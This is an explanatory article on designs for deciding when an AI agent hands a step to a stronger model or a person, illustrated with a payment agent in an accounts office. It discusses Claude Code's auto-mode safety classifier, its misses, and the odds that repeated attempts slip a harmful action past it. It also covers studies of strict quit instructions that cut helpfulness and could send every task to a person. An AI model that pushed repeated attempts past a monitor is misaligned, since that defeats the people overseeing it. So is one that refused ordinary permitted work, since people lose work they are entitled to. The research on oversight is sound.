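A stronger model can try an uncertain step before it goes to a person. A classifier can pick out the cases where a review is worthwhile, or the agent can decide for itself to stop. Fixed rules can reserve human review for actions where a mistake would be serious, however certain the model is. Another option is to let a run finish and retry it if the agent's final confidence is low. This avoids a review request, but it can't reverse a payment the agent has already sent.

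### Asking a stronger model first

In ReDAct, a system built by Piatrashyn and colleagues, a small, cheap model reasons about a step and proposes an action. The software then computes an uncertainty score from the action's tokens. If the score is above the threshold, the software discards the proposal and a large model reasons about the step from scratch. The large model's action goes ahead without any further check.

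Piatrashyn and colleagues set the threshold based on a target number of calls to the large model. They ran the small model alone on 100 tasks and chose the threshold that would have triggered about five calls per run. This method requires no labelled errors, but it is slightly inaccurate because the large model's actions change the steps that follow. With Qwen3-80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the large one, the actual average was 3.6 calls.

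These are the results for that pair on 400 tasks in the household simulation ALFWorld:

| Who chooses the actions | Successful runs | Calls to the large model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 68.3% | 0 | $9.22 |
| Large model at random steps | 77.0% | 1,487 | $14.15 |
| Large model at steps with high perplexity | 80.8% | 1,447 | $16.25 |
| Large model only | 78.3% | 9,898 | $45.21 |

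The large model handled about 15% as many steps as it did alone, and the success rate was at least as high. But calling the large model at random steps produced 8.7 of the 12.5 points of improvement. The remaining 3.8 points could be due to chance, although Piatrashyn and colleagues report that uncertainty-triggered calls beat random ones for every pair of models they tried. In MiniGrid, where the agent has to find a key and open a door, the same pair reached 95% with perplexity and 93% with random calls, while GPT-5.2 alone reached 99%.

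In ALFWorld, most calls to the stronger model came late in the run, after the small model had run into problems. The accounts agent might likewise call the stronger model only after working from the wrong supplier's record for several steps, though a late call can still prevent a wrong payment. ReDAct doesn't include human review, so the experiment can't show how many fewer review requests a clerk would receive.

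### Cascades that end with a person

*Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) puts a person at the end of such a chain. After the small model answers a question, either it or the larger model judges whether the answer is correct. The software compares the probabilities of "YES" and "NO" as the next token, much like P(True). It then uses 100 labelled answers to convert this comparison into a calibrated probability that the answer is correct, with a margin of error. The software sends the question to the larger model if the probability is low, and to a person if the margin is wide.

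The margin depends partly on the amount of labelled data. More labels make it narrower, so fewer questions would reach a person at the same threshold, even if the answers were just as likely to be wrong. However, the system adjusts its thresholds over time, giving a referral to a person a tenth of the penalty for an error.

One comparison used two Llama models of 1 and 8 billion parameters. When the larger model judged the answers to easy science questions, the chain gained 118% more accuracy per unit of additional computation than replacing the small model entirely. The advantage was 38% on harder science questions and indistinguishable from zero on two sets of medical exam questions. When the small model judged its own answers, the chain had no clear benefit on any of the four sets.

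Over 1,000 questions, the full chain had a lower combined penalty for errors, computing and referrals than either model alone on three of the four sets. However, the human expert was simulated. Each referral carried a fixed penalty and returned the correct answer, so the result depends on the expert never making a mistake.

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) used estimates of what reviews and errors cost in content moderation. Language models decided whether posts and videos broke a rule, answering "yes", "no", "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". A small classifier used the probabilities of these answers, the model's stated confidence and whether it had called the case inconclusive to estimate the chance that the decision was right. If the chance was too low, the case went to a person.

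If an answer is inconclusive because evidence is missing, a senior reviewer looks at the case, but if the problem is an unclear definition, the company revises its rule. In the accounts office, a senior reviewer would look at an unreadable invoice, while an invoice that no written policy covers would lead the company to revise its policy.

On about 900 decisions about text posts by GPT-4o-mini, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for token entropy. The test set contained 135 errors. The last column below adds the cost of all reviews to the cost of the errors that nobody caught:

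| Rule | Reviews | Errors caught | Published cost | Reviews plus missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0 | $127 | $127 |
| Token entropy | 339 | roughly 100–115 | $138 | about $230 |
| Classifier | 148 | roughly 95–100 | $38 | about $125 |

The published cost of $38 is too low to be a total, because the 148 reviews alone would cost $89. If 135 errors cost $127, each costs $0.94, and Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at about 64% of that, or $0.60. Their formula adds the cost of each missed error and also subtracts the avoided loss for each caught one, so it counts the saving from each caught error twice.

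With each error counted once, using the classifier still costs far less than using entropy but saves almost nothing compared with never asking for a review, as the cost ratio would suggest. A review that costs 64% as much as an error is worthwhile only if the chance of an error is above 64%, and about two thirds of the flagged decisions were wrong. In the accounts office, where a review costs €2 and a wrong payment might cost €1,000, the same classifier could save a lot.

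The classifier did not always rank cases better than entropy did. On videos, its AUROC for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was 0.68, compared with 0.75 for entropy. Bachar and colleagues also found that reasoning before answering made the models more confident without improving calibration. They therefore reported results only for direct answers, although agents usually reason before they act.

### Asking when help would change the result

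Even accurate predictions of failure send reviewers some cases that their answers can't fix. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) instead bases the decision to ask on the chance that help would materially improve the agent's output. A missed case is one where the agent acts alone when help would have improved the output. The aim is to ask as rarely as possible while keeping the share of missed cases below a limit, such as 20%.

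The best policy is provably to ask for help when the chance that it will improve the output exceeds a threshold. All requests count equally, but those with a 30% chance of improving the output prevent three times as many missed cases as those with a 10% chance. The agent should therefore start with the requests most likely to help and stop once it meets the limit.

In practice the software has only an estimate of this chance, and it learns whether help was useful only when it asks. Below the threshold it therefore still asks at random, for example in 10% of cases. With a limit of 20% and a step size of 0.015, the threshold changes as follows:

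- If help was useful in a case above the threshold, the threshold rises by 0.015 × 0.2 = 0.003.
- If help was useful in a random check below it, the threshold falls by 0.015 × (0.9 − 0.2) / 0.1 = 0.105.
- If help was not useful, the threshold stays the same.

A useful random check moves the threshold so much because it represents about ten similar cases, most of which the software never detects. The threshold's increases and decreases balance on average when the agent misses 20% of the cases where help would be useful.

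This limit holds in the long run for any score and any sequence of cases, even if they change over time, which conformal prediction usually can't guarantee. But the guarantee is weak when useful requests are rare. With these settings, the upper bound on the missed share after 1,000 useful cases is 94%, with 95% probability. The accounts office has 20 wrong payments a week, so it would need about a year to collect that many. In the experiments, the missed share settled near its target, so the bound is probably very cautious.

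Random checks also add requests. In the earlier example, the trigger let 504 payments a week through, four of them wrong. Checking a random 10% of these would give the clerk about 50 more requests a week, and these would include a wrong payment only about once every two and a half weeks.

Kiyani and colleagues tested the method on medical diagnosis, questions about tables, household plans and difficult mathematics. They first let each of three models decide when to ask, then limited the method to missing the same share of useful requests as that model had. When the method used a score learned from a numerical representation of the task's text, it made fewer requests than the model had in all 12 combinations of model and task. Using the model's confidence alone was unreliable and sometimes led to far more requests.

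The comparison is fair, but the limits were lenient. On household plans, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 34% or 51% of the useful requests, depending on how much a plan had to improve. The help came from stored information, tools and a stronger model, not from people.

With a real clerk, the limit would cover only the errors the clerk catches. The software would record every missed error as a case where help was not useful. A trigger trained on past approvals has the same labelling problem.

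### Letting the agent ask or quit

An agent can also stop without any external score. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 144 risky scenarios with simulated tools, including tools for bank accounts and payments. The user's instructions were harmless but left out something important, such as which of several people should get access to a house.

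One version of the prompt gave the agent the option to quit at any time. A stricter version required it to quit if it could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. Another language model scored the runs for safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Across 12 model configurations, the option to quit raised safety by 0.17. The strict instruction raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03.

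| Model | Safety, no option to quit | Safety, strict instruction | Helpfulness, no option to quit | Helpfulness, strict instruction | Runs it quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.01 | 2.22 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 1.96 | 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0% |

Helpfulness fell only slightly on average, partly because some open models hardly ever quit. Among the six proprietary models, helpfulness fell by about 0.10 and safety rose by 0.64, which is still a good trade-off in these scenarios.

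However, every scenario contained a risk, so the study doesn't show how often the agents would quit harmless tasks. That matters in the accounts office, where about 98% of the payments are correct. No agent can completely rule out negative consequences before paying €4,800, so one that followed the strict instruction literally would send every invoice to the clerk.

In a sample of 500,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. The most common reasons for stopping were to offer a choice between approaches (35%), to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%) and to clarify a vague request (13%). Another 12% of stops were to get missing credentials or access, which an agent may need even when it is certain what to do.

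Anthropic says it encourages this behaviour in training by placing Claude in ambiguous situations and reinforcing the choice to pause instead of making an assumption. The company sees the increase in questions on complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some awareness of its own uncertainty, but notes that Claude may ask at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. However, complex tasks also contain more decisions, so an agent that asked at random steps would ask more often on them too.

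### Fixed rules and an automated reviewer

A company can decide in advance which actions require a person. In an example from Anthropic, the software around the model could flag any expense above $100. In Claude Code, users and organisations can set an "ask" rule for a tool, and according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, no mode automatically approves a tool with this rule. A "deny" rule blocks an action in every mode. Anthropic also describes a human checkpoint for pushes, which send code changes to a shared project, and pull requests, which propose them.

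For everything else, Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions roughly by how much harm they could do. Reading and searching need no review. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can inspect them later through version control. A classifier decides whether to allow the remaining actions, such as shell commands and requests to outside services. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

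After three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If there is no user to ask, the process stops.

This fallback responds to repeated attempts, which may be a better sign of trouble than uncertainty, but a harmful action can get through before the fallback takes effect. If the classifier misses 17% of harmful actions, an agent that made three independent attempts would have a 43% chance (1 − 0.83³) of getting at least one through. Attempts at the same goal would probably be similar, though, so the classifier might block all of them or miss the first.

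In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the user as having agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Although the classifier did far better than the 1,053 testers, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

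An automated reviewer of this kind doesn't receive what the tools return, so in the accounts office it couldn't determine whether the agent took an account number from the supplier register, copied it from a forged invoice or made it up.

### The five designs on the payment agent

Two earlier cases show how the designs would probably differ. In one, the register lists two suppliers with nearly the same name. In the other, a forged invoice gives a new account number, which the agent copies with near certainty.

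| Design | Two similar suppliers | Forged account number |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model first | The stronger model chooses, perhaps wrongly | Both models may copy the number |
| Cascade with a trained classifier | The clerk probably gets a request | No request, unless past forgeries taught the classifier other signs |
| Rule based on the value of help | A request, once past answers show that the clerk can settle such cases | At first, a request only through a random check |
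| Agent asks or quits | A request if the agent notices both suppliers | A request if the agent compares the number with the register |
| Fixed rules with an automated reviewer | A request if a rule covers similar names or the amount is high | A request if a rule covers changed account numbers |

A fixed rule is the surest way to stop the forgery, and it doesn't use uncertainty at all. Token scores are more useful for the choice between suppliers, where the agent may be undecided. A stronger model would be a poor substitute for a clerk who knows both companies, but it could help more with an invoice that has a confusing layout, which it could interpret without human help.

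The designs can work together, but the office would have to compare the account number with the register after the last model has chosen it, because ReDAct carries out the large model's action without checking it.

### Whether uncertainty matters once the stakes are known

If the clerk can review every high-stakes action, an uncertainty score isn't needed to choose which of them to review. Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of agent actions are irreversible suggests that reviewing them all may be possible for many agents. A rule based on stakes also works with models that don't return token probabilities, and an auditor can read it. It also sends the clerk high-stakes errors that the model made with high confidence, though the clerk still has to notice them.

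In the accounts office, though, every successful run ends in a payment that may be irreversible. If the office reviewed every such payment, all 1,000 invoices a week would go to a clerk with time for 200. The office could review the largest payments first, or use the uncertainty score to choose which payments to review.

Suppose large payments are €5,000 each, small ones are €200 each, and 2% of both are wrong. The score has an AUROC of 0.73 for both sizes and follows the normal model used earlier. The table shows how much money in wrong payments would reach the clerk each week:

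| How the office chooses 200 payments | 100 large, 900 small | 500 large, 500 small |
|---|---|---|
| At random | €2,700 | €10,400 |
| Highest uncertainty scores | €6,800 | €26,000 |
| Largest payments first | €10,400 | €20,000 |
| Largest first, with the score choosing among equal amounts | €11,300 | €36,000 |

The score is most valuable when there are more high-stakes actions than anyone has time to review. With 100 large payments, the clerk can check all of them, so the score helps only in choosing among the small ones, which adds €900 a week. With 500 large payments, the clerk can check only 200. Choosing those 200 by score would lead the clerk to check about seven of the ten wrong large payments instead of four, and would add €16,000.

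These gains depend on the score finding errors that the office's other checks miss. If comparing invoices with the register already catches most of the errors with high uncertainty scores, the score would add much less. None of the studies of these five designs compared stakes alone with stakes and a token score together. The accounts office could make that comparison with last year's payments by ranking each week's invoices both ways and adding up the wrong payments among the first 200 in each ranking.
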